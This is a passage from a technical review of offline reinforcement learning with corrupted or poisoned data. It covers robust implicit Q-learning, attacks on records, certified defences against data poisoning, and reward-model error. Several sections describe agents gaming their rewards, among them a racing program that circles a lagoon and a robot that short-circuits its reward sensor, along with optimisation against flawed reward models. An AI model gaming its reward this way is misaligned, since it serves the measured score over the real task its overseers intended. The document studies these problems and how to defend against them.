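Cloning lost 0.4 per cent of its clean-data score under random corruption, the smallest loss of any method. But its clean score was only about 24, so the small loss doesn't show that the policy was good. On a second dataset, half of it from an expert, cloning averaged 69 under random corruption, ahead of CQL (64), EDAC (19) and MSG (8).

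### Why implicit Q-learning held up

IQL learns a value Q(s, a) for each recorded action and a value V(s) for each state. The target for Q is r + γV(s′), where the discount factor γ = 0.99 makes each reward count 1 per cent less than the one before. IQL fits V to the Q-values of the recorded actions using a squared error with weight 0.7 when V is too low and 0.3 when it is too high. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, V settles at 0.7 instead of the average, 0.5. This weighting moves V towards the values of the better actions, and IQL never has to estimate the value of an action missing from the data.

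The policy then imitates the data, giving each recorded action the weight

exp( β (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ), with β = 3.

An action estimated to be 0.5 better than V gets a weight of 4.5, and one estimated to be 0.5 worse gets a weight of 0.22. If corruption distorts the values, the policy imitates the wrong actions more strongly, but they are still actions recorded in the dataset. EDAC and MSG instead move the policy towards the action with the highest estimated value after the penalty, so a large error in the estimates can lead them to actions that are not in the dataset.

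To check this explanation, Yang, Zhong and colleagues changed one part of IQL at a time on Hopper and Walker2d, with 10 per cent corruption of each element. When they kept the value learning but had the policy maximise Q directly, the score dropped to nearly zero, below behaviour cloning. Removing the asymmetric loss but keeping the imitation lowered the score much less.

The imitation step cannot be the whole explanation, though, because SQL also uses weighted imitation and scored only 3 with corrupted states, far below plain behavior cloning.

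### What the theorem covers

The theoretical argument compares the policy that IQL would learn from clean data with the one it learns from corrupted data. The first policy's value exceeds the second's by at most

R/(1 − γ)² · [ √(2M) (√e₁ + √e₂) + 2√(Mζ/N) ].

R is the largest possible reward, and e₁ and e₂ measure the networks' error in fitting their targets with clean and corrupted data. M is a coverage ratio similar to κ. The cumulative corruption ζ now has two parts. False rewards and next states add twice the error they cause in the Bellman operator, and false states and actions add the logarithm of the factor by which they change how often each action appears in a state.

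The square root comes from the exponential weights. The theorem sets β = 1 instead of 3, so shifting an action's estimated advantage by x multiplies its weight by eˣ. After the weights are rescaled into probabilities, the action's log-probability changes by at most 2x if all shifts in that state are at most x. Pinsker's inequality bounds the change in the probabilities in terms of the square root of the average change in log-probability. If a constant fraction ε of the records is false, the corruption term is of order √ε, the same as for robust value iteration under partial coverage.

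The constants are again large. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, while no policy can lose more than 100R if rewards are never negative. Even with M = 1 and perfect imitation, the bound falls below 100R only when ζ/N is less than 1/40,000. The bound also suits small tabular problems better than robots with continuous states and actions. For such robots, most actions never appear in a given state's records, so the factor that measures false actions is infinite.

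A more basic limitation is that the proof assumes IQL finds the optimal value function despite the corruption. It therefore explains why the imitation step tolerates modest errors, but not how the learner gets good values from false records. The experiments show that IQL fails at learning these values, since false next states cut its average score to 19.

### Three changes to implicit Q-learning

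A false next state can be one that the robot never reaches, so V may give it an extreme value. Yang, Zhong and colleagues measured the targets r + γV(s′) after training and found that false next states gave them heavy tails: most targets were ordinary, but a few were enormous. False rewards had little effect on the shape of the distribution. Squared error lets the few enormous targets dominate, so Robust IQL (RIQL) replaces it with the Huber loss,

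x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise.

With the Huber loss, an error larger than δ affects the estimate no more than an error of δ does. Suppose nine targets equal 10 and one equals −990. Squared error gives their average, −90, while the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 9.9. On Walker2d and Hopper with 20 per cent corruption of every element, removing the Huber loss reduced RIQL's performance more than removing either of the other two changes. The Huber loss helped most against corrupted rewards and next states.

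The paper also proves that, for a fixed V, Huber regression finds the right Q-values as data accumulate if the noise in the targets averages zero, even if its variance is infinite. The adversarial attack on next states breaks the zero-average condition because it lowers the value of every next state it changes. RIQL still averaged 54 under that attack, compared with 9 for IQL.

The second change is to how the learner combines several Q-networks. IQL trains two and uses the lower estimate. This helps against most corruption, because the networks tend to disagree about false records and the lower estimate reduces those records' weight. But when next states are false, the lower estimate reduces V, which reduces the next round of targets, and the values diverge towards minus infinity. RIQL trains three or five networks and takes a low quantile of their estimates, which is less severe than the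 minimum. If five networks estimate 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, for example, the 0.25 quantile is 4. This change helped most against false states and actions.

RIQL also rescales each state coordinate to mean zero and standard deviation one. Earlier work found that this made little difference on clean data, but here it helped against all four kinds of corruption.

Together, the changes raised the average score by 38 per cent under random corruption and 70 per cent under adversarial corruption. Most of the gain came on data with false next states, where the score rose from 19 to 58 under random corruption. Training took about 6 per cent longer. On AntMaze, where a simulated ant earns a reward only for reaching its goal, RIQL scored 35 and IQL 19 under milder corruption, while cloning and EDAC scored zero.

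### How far the attacks are from the worst case

These scores are consistent with the lower bound of order dHε, which applies to worst-case corruption. At ε = 0.3, an adversary could rewrite every record of the rarest action in any table with four or more cells. The benchmark instead corrupts randomly chosen records and limits the size of most changes.

The reward attacks make the data noisier but do not change which policy looks best on average, whereas the adversary in the lower-bound proof makes the best action look worthless. If 30 per cent of the rewards have their sign reversed, regardless of state and action, the average recorded reward for every action is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true one. The random attack replaces 30 per cent of the rewards with numbers that average zero, which leaves 0.7 times the true reward. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change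 which policy is best, so a learner that only averaged the rewards would still find that policy with enough data.

When Yang, Zhong and colleagues doubled the size of the reversed rewards, the multiplier fell to 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. IQL's score dropped from 57 to 25 on Hopper and from 74 to 23 on Walker2d. RIQL's score dropped from 66 to 36 on Hopper, but only from 85 to 81 on Walker2d.

Random corruption can harm a learner more than an attack that uses value estimates. CQL's average score was 24 when the false states were random and 48 when they were adversarial. The attack searched for states to which one particular network, trained on clean data, assigned low values, and these need not be the states that mislead CQL.

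In *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) found that a fixed total perturbation does more damage when it is concentrated on the most influential records than when it is spread evenly or at random. In their tests, IQL lost the smallest share of its score but also had the lowest score on clean data.

EDAC and MSG estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among networks trained on the same corrupted data, and those networks can all produce the same wrong value. Neither method has the corruption bonus or the robust regression of robust value iteration, so their collapse is not evidence against the pessimistic methods that have proofs.

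### Choosing the settings

RIQL has three main settings: the number of networks, the quantile and the Huber threshold δ. Yang, Zhong and colleagues tried 24 combinations and reported a separate choice for each robot and kind of corruption. On Hopper, δ was 0.1 for random false actions and 1 for random false next states. The settings for IQL's value and policy steps were the same in every case.

All the scores come from running the finished policies in an uncorrupted simulator. A clinic could not try 24 policies on its patients, and it would not know whether the doses, the outcomes or the blood pressures were false. It would have to choose a policy using only the corrupted records, and no test measured how well RIQL performs under that condition. Some of RIQL's lead over IQL may therefore come from tuning.

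Five networks, the 0.1 quantile and δ = 1 may be a usable default, since these settings gave the best or nearly the best results on both robots tested when all four elements were corrupted. When only the next states are corrupted, however, the recommended quantile is higher, because 0.1 makes the values too pessimistic.

### Small datasets and linked records

Later comparisons changed the ranking. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from a sequence of past states and actions and the total reward still to come, without estimating values. If one state is false, the earlier ones still carry information. On the full locomotion data it had scored 46 under random corruption, well behind RIQL's 60. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on much smaller datasets, again with 30 per cent random corruption,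 and introduced a robust version. This version drops random parts of its internal features during training, gives less weight to records it predicts badly, and gradually replaces suspicious actions and rewards with its own predictions.

| Tasks | Cloning | RIQL | Decision Transformer | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 10% of the data | 9 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 25 | 35 | 34 | 47 |
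| Tasks with a robot hand, 1% of the data | 59 | 39 | 81 | 98 |
| Average | 31 | 29 | 45 | 58 |

Xu and colleagues stress that RIQL scored below plain cloning on average. This is entirely due to the robot-hand tasks, where copying the data already works well. RIQL beat cloning on the other two groups of tasks. UWMSG averaged 3.5 and scored zero on the kitchen and hand tasks.

The number of corrupted records also depends on how the dataset stores states. In the tests of RIQL, a false next state in one record left the same state intact in the following record. Yang, Zhong and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that offline methods often load separate tuples into memory, where each element can be corrupted independently. But if a sensor fails, both records contain the false reading. If 30 per cent of states are false in this way, and errors are independent from one state to the next, about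 half of all records contain at least one false state.

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used linked corruption, and RIQL lost most of its advantage over IQL. Across twelve tasks with randomly corrupted states, IQL averaged 24.9 and RIQL 24.7. When states, actions and rewards were all corrupted adversarially, IQL scored 33.6 and RIQL 27.5. RIQL led only when all three were corrupted randomly, with 22.9 to IQL's 19.0. On the three full locomotion datasets from the original tests, with randomly corrupted states, IQL averaged 28 and RIQL 23.

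ADG repairs the data before any learner trains on them, using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. The first model trains only at noise levels high enough to hide most of the difference between clean and corrupted records, so it is less likely to memorise the corruption. This model then flags records that seem to contain extra noise. A second model learns from the remaining records and reconstructs the flagged ones from their neighbours in the trajectory.

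With random false states, this raised scores from 25 to 37 for IQL, from 25 to 40 for RIQL and from 45 to 58 for the Decision Transformer. Deleting the corrupted records was less effective on small datasets, even when the researchers knew which ones they were, because it left gaps in the trajectories. The theory behind the detector concerns added Gaussian noise of limited size. Plausible but false records written by an adversary would be harder to detect.

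Xu and Chen trained RIQL to prefer network weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly. This raised its HalfCheetah score with random false states from 26 to between 28 and 34 for batches of 16 or more records, but the score fell to 10 with batches of two. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) applies the same kinds of corruption to learners that go on to collect data after offline training, and corrupts the new data as well.

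### Trusted demonstrations and randomised actions

A small set of trusted records could help when the learner cannot test its policies. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) assumes that someone has verified a few expert trajectories. The method trains a classifier to tell these from the main dataset. If the classifier estimates that a trajectory has probability p of belonging to the trusted set, that trajectory gets weight p/(1 − p), limited to between 0.001 and 2. The policy is then trained to imitate the main dataset using these weights.

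Pandian and Baheri's method kept more than 80 per cent of its clean-data performance with up to 60 per cent of trajectories corrupted. Plain behavioural cloning kept about half of its performance at 60 per cent corruption. They also prove an error bound that does not depend on the share of corrupted trajectories, α, but it holds only if the upper limit on the weights is at least 1/(1 − α). They set this limit to 2, which is high enough for α up to 50 per cent. An α of 80 per cent would require a limit of at least 5.

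They report good results even when every trajectory is corrupted. On HalfCheetah with false actions, their method still earned more than 10,000, compared with about 2,500 for plain cloning. Reweighting alone does not readily explain this, because there are no clean trajectories left to favour. The trusted set was fairly large, at 20 per cent of the expert trajectories, and the comparison left out IQL, RIQL and a policy that only imitated that set.

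*Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a learner that generates several candidate actions for each state. Training pulls the candidates towards the recorded action, pushes them away from each other and favours those with high estimated values. The researchers replaced 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the actions with random ones during data collection. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Drift Q-learning had the highest success rate at every level. In a large ant maze, an older method, ReBRAC, did better at 20 and 30 per cent, and Drift Q-learning led only at 40 per cent. The main setting, which balances imitation against estimated value, again differed between environments.

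Unlike the others, this test changed the rule for collecting data, so the robot apparently carried out the random actions and the records correctly show what followed. If so, the cumulative corruption ζ is zero. The data contain more bad decisions, but also more evidence about rarely tried actions, which a dataset with falsified actions would not provide.

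## Certificates that count how many poisoned trajectories are harmless

A certificate is a number computed for one trained system, and its guarantee holds against any attack that poisons up to that many trajectories. For example, a clinic might learn that no change to ten or fewer trajectories could alter the dose its policy gives a particular patient. Benchmark scores cover only the attacks that researchers tried. The proved bounds cover every attack, but they often exceed the largest possible loss.

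*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first certificates for offline reinforcement learning. It adapted a defence that Levine and Feizi devised to protect image classifiers against poisoning, the security term for tampering with training data. The defence works with any learning algorithm, including neural networks.

### Fifty policies and a vote

COPA splits the trajectories into u parts, trains one policy on each part, and lets the policies vote on every action. A trajectory's contents determine which part it joins. For Atari games, the rule adds up all the pixel values in the trajectory and takes the remainder after division by u. Adding or removing a trajectory therefore changes only one part, and so at most one policy. If the rule used the trajectory's position in the file instead, deleting one trajectory would shift all the later ones and could change every policy.

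Suppose that 50 policies vote 35 to 15 for the standard dose over the high dose. Each change to the data can switch one vote, which takes one from the leader and gives one to the rival, so the margin of 20 shrinks by two. After nine changes the vote is at worst 26 to 24. After ten it may be 25 to 25, and COPA then picks whichever action comes first in a fixed order. The vote therefore tolerates ten changes if the standard dose wins ties and nine if the high dose does. In general, the number is

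K = ⌊ (n_a − n_a′ − t) / 2 ⌋,

where n_a is the winner's votes, n_a′ the rival's, and t is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 otherwise. With several rivals, the smallest K applies. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one and the new one may belong to different parts. Ten changes therefore cover only five replacements.

The guarantee holds for every dataset within K changes of the one the clinic has. So if someone has already tampered with the files but made no more than K changes, the clean files would have led to the same dose.

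The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset, and 50 policies can never tolerate more than 25 changes. Twenty-five is 0.02 per cent of the 121,892 trajectories Wu and colleagues had for the game Freeway. Tolerating changes to 1 per cent would take at least 2,438 policies with about 50 trajectories each. In general, tolerating changes to a fraction ε leaves each policy with at most 1/(2ε) trajectories on average, however many the clinic collects.

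### Voting over several steps

In some states the vote is nearly even, and an adversary can concentrate on those. Wu and colleagues call them bottleneck states. One example is the moment in the game Breakout when the ball is about to reach the paddle. To protect such states, the researchers also tried adding up the votes over the last few steps.

In one example, six policies split 3 to 3 between two actions in the current state, so a single change could reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, however, the same policies cast 36 votes for one action and 6 for the other. A poisoned policy can switch all seven of its votes, reducing the margin of 30 by at most 14, so the decision survives two changes. A variant that chooses the window with the largest average margin survives only one, because the adversary can also influence the choice of window.

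Adding up votes makes sense only if the right action rarely changes from one step to the next. In Freeway, the player crosses a road and nearly always moves forward. Breakout and the driving simulator Highway require frequent changes of action. The table shows average results for 50 policies trained with deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard method.

| | Freeway | Breakout | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
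| Reward, one policy trained on all the data | 12.0 | 97.6 | 28.9 |
| Reward, one-step vote | 11.0 | 60.3 | 29.1 |
| Reward, four-step vote | 11.7 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| Changes tolerated, one-step vote | 16.8 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| Changes tolerated, four-step vote | 17.2 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

The longer window helped slightly in Freeway. In the other two environments it tolerated fewer changes and cost more than half of the reward.

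### Why a guarantee on total reward must search possible futures

Certificates for single actions do not guarantee a total reward. If the adversary can change one action, the policy may reach states it would otherwise never have visited, where the certificates along the original path do not apply.

Wu and colleagues therefore search a tree of possible futures. For a given number of changes K, they work out which actions the adversary could cause to win the vote in each state. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes and K is 5. The last action can reach at most 6 votes. If its rivals win ties, the adversary must also cut both of them to 5, which would take nine changes, so the action cannot win. The search follows every action that can win until the episode ends, and the lowest total reward on any path is the certified bound. It then raises K to the next value at which a new action becomes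 possible, and explores the new branches.

The tree search works only if the starting state is fixed and each action has a single, known result. The tree can grow exponentially, so Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. Even without poisoning, the policies had earned only 4 and 2 points by then. In Highway, the search covered the full 30-step episode.

The bound is also conservative, because the search lets the adversary control a different set of K policies in each state. A real adversary has to choose once, before training, which parts of the data to poison.

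### Noise in place of separate parts

A false trajectory can completely control one of COPA's policies but cannot affect the others. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) instead lets every trajectory affect every policy, but only slightly, by using differential privacy, a technique for hiding whether any one person's record was in a dataset. Privacy and protection against poisoning both require models that barely respond to a change in one sample, as *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) points out.

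In each round of training, the algorithm draws a random sample of trajectories and computes the update that each would make to the network. It shortens any update longer than a fixed limit, averages the updates and adds Gaussian noise. A poisoned trajectory can therefore shift the average only slightly, and the noise largely masks the shift.

The noise means that the same data can produce different policies. Differential privacy limits how far tampering can shift the probabilities of these outcomes. If two datasets D and D′ differ in r trajectories, then for every set S of policies,

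Pr[ policy trained on D is in S ] ≤ e^ω · Pr[ policy trained on D′ is in S ] + δ.

Both ω and δ grow with r and shrink as the noise increases. (The privacy literature writes ε for ω.)

This leads directly to a bound on expected return. If total reward lies between 0 and b, its average equals the integral, over all thresholds from 0 to b, of the probability that the reward exceeds the threshold. The inequality limits how far each of these probabilities can fall, so

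return after poisoning ≥ e^(−ω) · ( clean return − bδ ).

If δ is zero and each false trajectory adds 0.01 to ω, a policy with a clean return of 80 keeps a return of at least 48.5 after 50 false trajectories and 29.4 after 100. The method doesn't need a search, so it also works for random environments and continuous actions.

To certify single actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with independent noise and use their votes to estimate the probability that training produces a policy that prefers each action. The certificate holds if the leading action would stay ahead after its probability fell and the runner-up's rose by as much as the inequality allows. If all 50 policies agree and there are three actions, the leader's probability is at least 0.85 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and any other action's is at most 0.15. At 0.01 per trajectory, the leader then stays ahead for up to 87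 false trajectories, whereas a unanimous vote in COPA tolerates 25 changes.

The number of trajectories certified depends heavily on how the privacy loss over thousands of training rounds is calculated. With medium noise in Freeway, the average certificate was 0.7 trajectories under the standard (ω, δ) calculation and 58.7 under a tighter version, Rényi differential privacy.

Liu and colleagues also ran COPA's one-step vote on their own data. The table compares the two methods at noise levels that give similar rewards on clean data, again with DQN.

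| Game | Method | Clean reward | Trajectories tolerated, average | Trajectories tolerated, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | Vote | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway | Noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | Vote | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | Noise | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

Noise is clearly better in Freeway. In Breakout it mainly helps in the states where the policies already agree, and the average hardly changes.

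The difference looks much larger in Liu and colleagues' abstract, which reports that performance falls by no more than half with up to 7 per cent of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. Both figures are for Freeway, but the datasets differ in size. Seven per cent of Liu and colleagues' 976 trajectories is about 70, and 0.008 per cent of COPA's 121,892 is about ten. Since the number of changes COPA tolerates depends on the number of policies and not on the size of the dataset, the sevenfold difference in trajectories is a fairer comparison than the nearly 900-fold difference in percentages.

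With a different version of the noisy training, the defence can also certify against altered visits instead of altered trajectories. In Freeway, the action certificates then cover an average of 146 altered visits anywhere in the data. A certificate for 58 trajectories covers far more altered data, because each trajectory contains about 2,000 visits, but it holds only if the adversary alters no more than 58 trajectories.

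### Certified and measured returns

Liu and colleagues attacked their own defence on HalfCheetah, a simulated robot from the earlier benchmarks. In some of the 2,000 trajectories, they replaced the rewards with random numbers or reversed the rewards' signs. Without an attack, the defended policies had a return of 87.0.

| Trajectories attacked | Certified minimum | Measured, random rewards | Measured, reversed rewards |
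|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 23.2 | 75.9 | 61.0 |

The measured return stays well above the certified minimum, and the gap widens as the attack grows. Part of the gap may exist because the attacks were weak, since neither altered states or actions or targeted the noisy training. The experiment therefore cannot show how loose the bound is.

The certified minimum may be slightly too high. It starts from an estimate of the clean return, based on ten runs of each of 50 policies, and subtracts a margin for sampling error. That margin is about 9 per cent of the largest possible reward if all 500 runs are treated as independent, but the ten runs of each policy share the same training noise. Using only one run per policy would make the runs independent and raise the margin to 28 per cent.

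### Later certificates for classifiers

Most later work on certificates concerns image classifiers. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improved on the voting method that COPA adapts. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) does not require splitting the training data into separate parts. It also covers backdoor attacks, in which the adversary plants a pattern during training and later uses it to trigger a wrong answer.

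The closest successor from 2026 is *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, which also tests only image classifiers. It gives stronger guarantees by tracking the smallest valid δ for every ω, instead of using a single pair, and by certifying additions and removals separately. It also corrects an earlier privacy-based analysis that ignored how the combined influence of altered records grows with their number. The method requires a noisy training procedure but nothing specific to images, so it could probably tighten the certificates for offline reinforcement learning too, though nobody seems to have tried this yet.

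### Stable does not mean good

These certificates need no linear model, no assumption about coverage and no estimate of ε. But they compare the learned policy only with the one the same algorithm would have learned from slightly different data, not with the best policy, so a rule that ignores the records and always prescribes the usual dose would be certified against any number of poisoned trajectories.

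Stability also reduces performance on clean data. In Breakout, raising the noise from its lowest to its highest level increased the average number of tolerated trajectories from 3.9 to 21.7 for C51, another learning algorithm, but lowered the clean reward from 369 to 103. Without noise, the clean reward was 389.

A clinic could use the action certificates to find decisions that have a narrow margin and deserve a second opinion, since these certificates need only the trained policies and the patient's current state. The guarantees on total reward are harder to use, because COPA requires the result of every action and Liu and colleagues' method requires running the policies in a clean environment. A clinic that could safely run its policies this way would already know how well they perform. The inequality would then be more useful in reverse, to bound how much better a policy trained on clean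 records could have been.

This does not contradict the proof that no learner can adapt to an unknown ε under partial coverage, because that proof concerns learners that approach the best policy when the data are clean. In the earlier two-action example, action 1 makes up 5 per cent of 10,000 records and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for action 2. If 50 policies learn from 200 records each, about 45 of them prefer action 1, and the vote tolerates about 20 changes. The adversary in that example can replace 200 records, which counts as 400 changes, so the certificate does not cover the attack.

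To withstand 400 changes, the vote would need at least 800 policies in complete agreement, each trained on about 12 records. Roughly half of the policies would have no record of action 1 in their training data, so they could not all learn that it is better. They could all choose action 2 if they avoid actions without evidence, and the certificate would cover the attack, but on clean data this choice loses 0.2 per decision. So although the clinic never has to state ε, it must still decide in advance how much tampering to withstand when it sets the number of policies or the level of noise.

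## Treating a wrong reward model as corrupted data

Rewards can be wrong even when nobody has tampered with the data. Suppose a clinic has accurate records of patients, doses and next visits, but doctors scored the outcomes of only a few thousand patients. The clinic trains a reward model on those scores and uses it to fill in the reward for every other record. A learning algorithm handles the model's mistakes exactly as it would handle rewards changed by an adversary, so the bounds for corrupted data should also apply to these mistakes.

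### From reward error to cumulative corruption

Let r(s, a) be the true mean reward and r̂(s, a) the model's estimate. The states, actions and next states are genuine, so the expected value of the next state cancels when we compare the true Bellman operator B with the operator B̂ that the model's labels describe:

| (Bf)(s, a) − (B̂f)(s, a) | = | r(s, a) − r̂(s, a) |.

If a reward model's errors are treated as corruption, the cumulative corruption ζ is the sum of their absolute values over all records. Ye's definition of ζ includes misspecification, so this treatment needs no extra assumption. If the data cover all d directions of a linear MDP about equally well, the errors add a loss of order dζ/n. A reward model cannot falsify a state or an action, so its errors also satisfy the main restriction on Ye's adversary.

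For example, a dataset might cover 20 doses, with 500 patients on each and one visit per patient, for 10,000 records in total. One reward model is off by 0.01 on every record. Another is correct on 99 per cent of the records and off by 1 on the other 100, because it counts a missed follow-up visit as a recovery, and all 100 missed visits involve the same dose. The total error is 100 in both cases, so the bound is 20 × 100/10,000 = 0.2 for both, up to constants.

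| | Error of 0.01 on every record | Error of 1 on 1 per cent of records |
|---|---|---|
| Total error ζ | 100 | 100 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Bound, dζ/n | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest error in a dose's average | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Most that choosing the best average can lose | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The bound is accurate for the second model and ten times too high for the first. Small errors on every record cannot add up in a table, because each estimate is an average, and the average of 500 errors of 0.01 is at most 0.01. With general linear features, they can add up a little. If no error exceeds 0.01 and coverage is even, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error of any least-squares estimate to 0.01 × √d, or about 0.045. Choosing the action with the highest estimate then loses at most 0.09, less than half of the bound.

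For longer episodes of H visits, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each visit, an average error of 0.01 per visit gives a bound of order 0.01 × dH. For H = 10, that is 2 out of a maximum total reward of 10.

### Where the translation gives little

As with a fixed share of false records, the bound stays at 0.2 however many records the clinic adds. The sampling error falls to that level at about 200,000 records. After that, the clinic would gain more by asking doctors to score more outcomes and retraining the reward model. More scores reduce the error from having few scores, but not the error that remains because the model is too simple to represent the true reward. Some theory gives this remaining error its own term instead of counting it as corruption, as *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) does for learners that collect their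 own data.

Under partial coverage, the learner also needs to know ζ. This is easier for a clinic with a reward model than for one facing a secret adversary, because the clinic can audit the model. If the model's errors are all-or-nothing, as with the missed visits, and doctors find none in 300 randomly chosen records, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Lowering the bound from 0.2 to 0.02 would take about 3,000 checks without an error. The audit only works if the doctors can establish the true reward, which is harder when they disagree.

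The most serious gap concerns behaviour that the dataset does not contain. Suppose the model gives a perfect score to a 21st dose that nobody has prescribed and that never works. This error adds nothing to ζ, because no record contains that dose. It does no harm if the learner uses the model's scores only on existing records and is pessimistic about everything else. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026), which studies datasets with rewards on only some records, relies on pessimism in this way to keep the learned policy among the states and actions that the dataset covers. But a learner that can use the model to score any dose will choose the 21st. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually works this way for language models, since the policy writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them.

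### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues studied wrong rewards in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), four years before Zhang and colleagues formalised the offline problem. In their model, each state s has a true reward R(s), but the learner observes C_s(R(s)), where the function C_s can distort the reward differently in each state. In one of their examples, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It lost every race but scored about 20 per cent more than a winning run. In another, a household robot gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

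They considered assuming that the observed reward is always within some small ε of the true one, but all their examples violate this assumption. The examples are more like the missed follow-up visits, with large errors in a few places, than like the model that is off by 0.01 everywhere.

Learning is hopeless if the distortion is unrestricted. The proof resembles the two-clinic comparison in the lower bound for corrupted data. For any true reward R, some distortion makes the observations identical to those under the opposite reward, 1 − R. A policy that earns x per step under one reward earns 1 − x under the other, so the worst-case loss of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

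Limiting the number of distorted states is not enough to protect the learner. Everitt and colleagues let the learner move freely between states, made high rewards common and allowed only two distorted states. A learner that tries to infer the true rewards still settles on some state after exploring. The same observations could arise if that state had the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst had the highest. With 100 states that might be distorted, the loss is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

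One remedy is quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the learner picks at random among all states with an observed reward of at least δ. Suppose one of 1,000 states is distorted and at least 32 states reach δ = 0.968. At most one of those 32 or more states is false, so the learner's expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968 ≈ 0.94, which is at most about 0.06 below the maximum of 1.

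The corruption bound guarantees nothing here. If the 1,000 states are equally common in a dataset, one state with an error of 1 gives ζ/n = 0.001, and multiplying by d = 1,000 gives 1. Quantilisation does better because it also assumes that many states are nearly as good as the best one. This assumption fails in the lower-bound construction for corrupted data, where nearly all actions are worthless.

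In experiments on a small grid, performance depended heavily on that assumption. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, while goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupted tile, averaging an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of about 0.01. Quantilisation at δ = 0.8 averaged a true reward of 0.77 with four goal tiles, but only 0.05 with one.

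### How optimisation finds the errors

Training a policy against a reward model tends to raise both the model's score and the true reward at first, but later the true reward may fall while the score keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation or reward hacking, and the boat that circles in the lagoon is an example.

Part of the cause is the same selection effect that favours rarely recorded doses. Suppose the quality of 100 answers and the model's errors about them are independent, with Gaussian distributions of equal variance. The highest-scoring answer then scores about 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the average, but only half of that lead comes from higher quality, and the rest is error. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) calls this kind of error the most fundamental and unavoidable, and finds that a reward model's accuracy can be insufficient to predict overoptimisation.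 In the Gaussian case, though, the chosen answer is still far better than average. The true reward falls only if the errors are larger or more systematic among the highest-scoring answers.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact example with a small set of possible outputs. One flawed reward model overrates bad outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. As optimisation against it becomes stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40. A second reward model makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and optimising against it lowers the true reward from the start. Even a search within a restricted family of policies ended with a score of 0.87 and a true reward of 0.04.

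The largest overestimate is 0.9 for both models, so it does not distinguish them. Cumulative corruption would reflect the second model's error, because a dataset from the starting policy contains the overrated output many times. It would largely fail to reflect the first model's errors, because the outputs that model overrates are rare in such a dataset. The damage therefore depends on both the errors in the data and how far the new policy moves away from the data.

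### A penalty for moving away from the data

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a bound that depends on both. They study language models that learn from a fixed set of human comparisons between answers, and use the coverage measure

c(π) = E_π[ π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ],

where π_ref is the policy that produced the answers and x is the prompt. In a clinic with 20 equally common doses, c is 1 for the existing mix of doses and 20 for a policy that always gives the same dose.

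Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on data from π_ref. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error under another policy π is at most e√c(π). This suggests training the policy to maximise the model's reward minus βc(π), which is a χ² penalty up to constants. For every policy,

e√c(π) ≤ βc(π) + e²/(4β),

so the penalised score can exceed the true value by at most e²/(4β), however far the policy moves. If β suits the comparison policy π̃, the total loss against π̃ is at most 2e√c(π̃). Like the bonus in robust value iteration, the penalty is a form of pessimism.

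The usual penalty in this field, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, grows too slowly to have the same effect. If a policy always gives an answer that π_ref gives with probability 1 in 10,000, c is 10,000 and the model's error may be 100 times larger than in the data, but the KL divergence is only ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2.

An example with four possible answers shows the difference. The reference policy gives answer 0 half the time, answers 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and answer 3 otherwise. Answer 0 is worth 0.5 and answer 3 is worth nothing. One of answers 1 and 2 is worth 1, and the other is worth nothing. With n comparisons, there is about a 14 per cent chance that neither answer 1 nor answer 2 appears in the data, and then the learner can only guess which one is worth 1.

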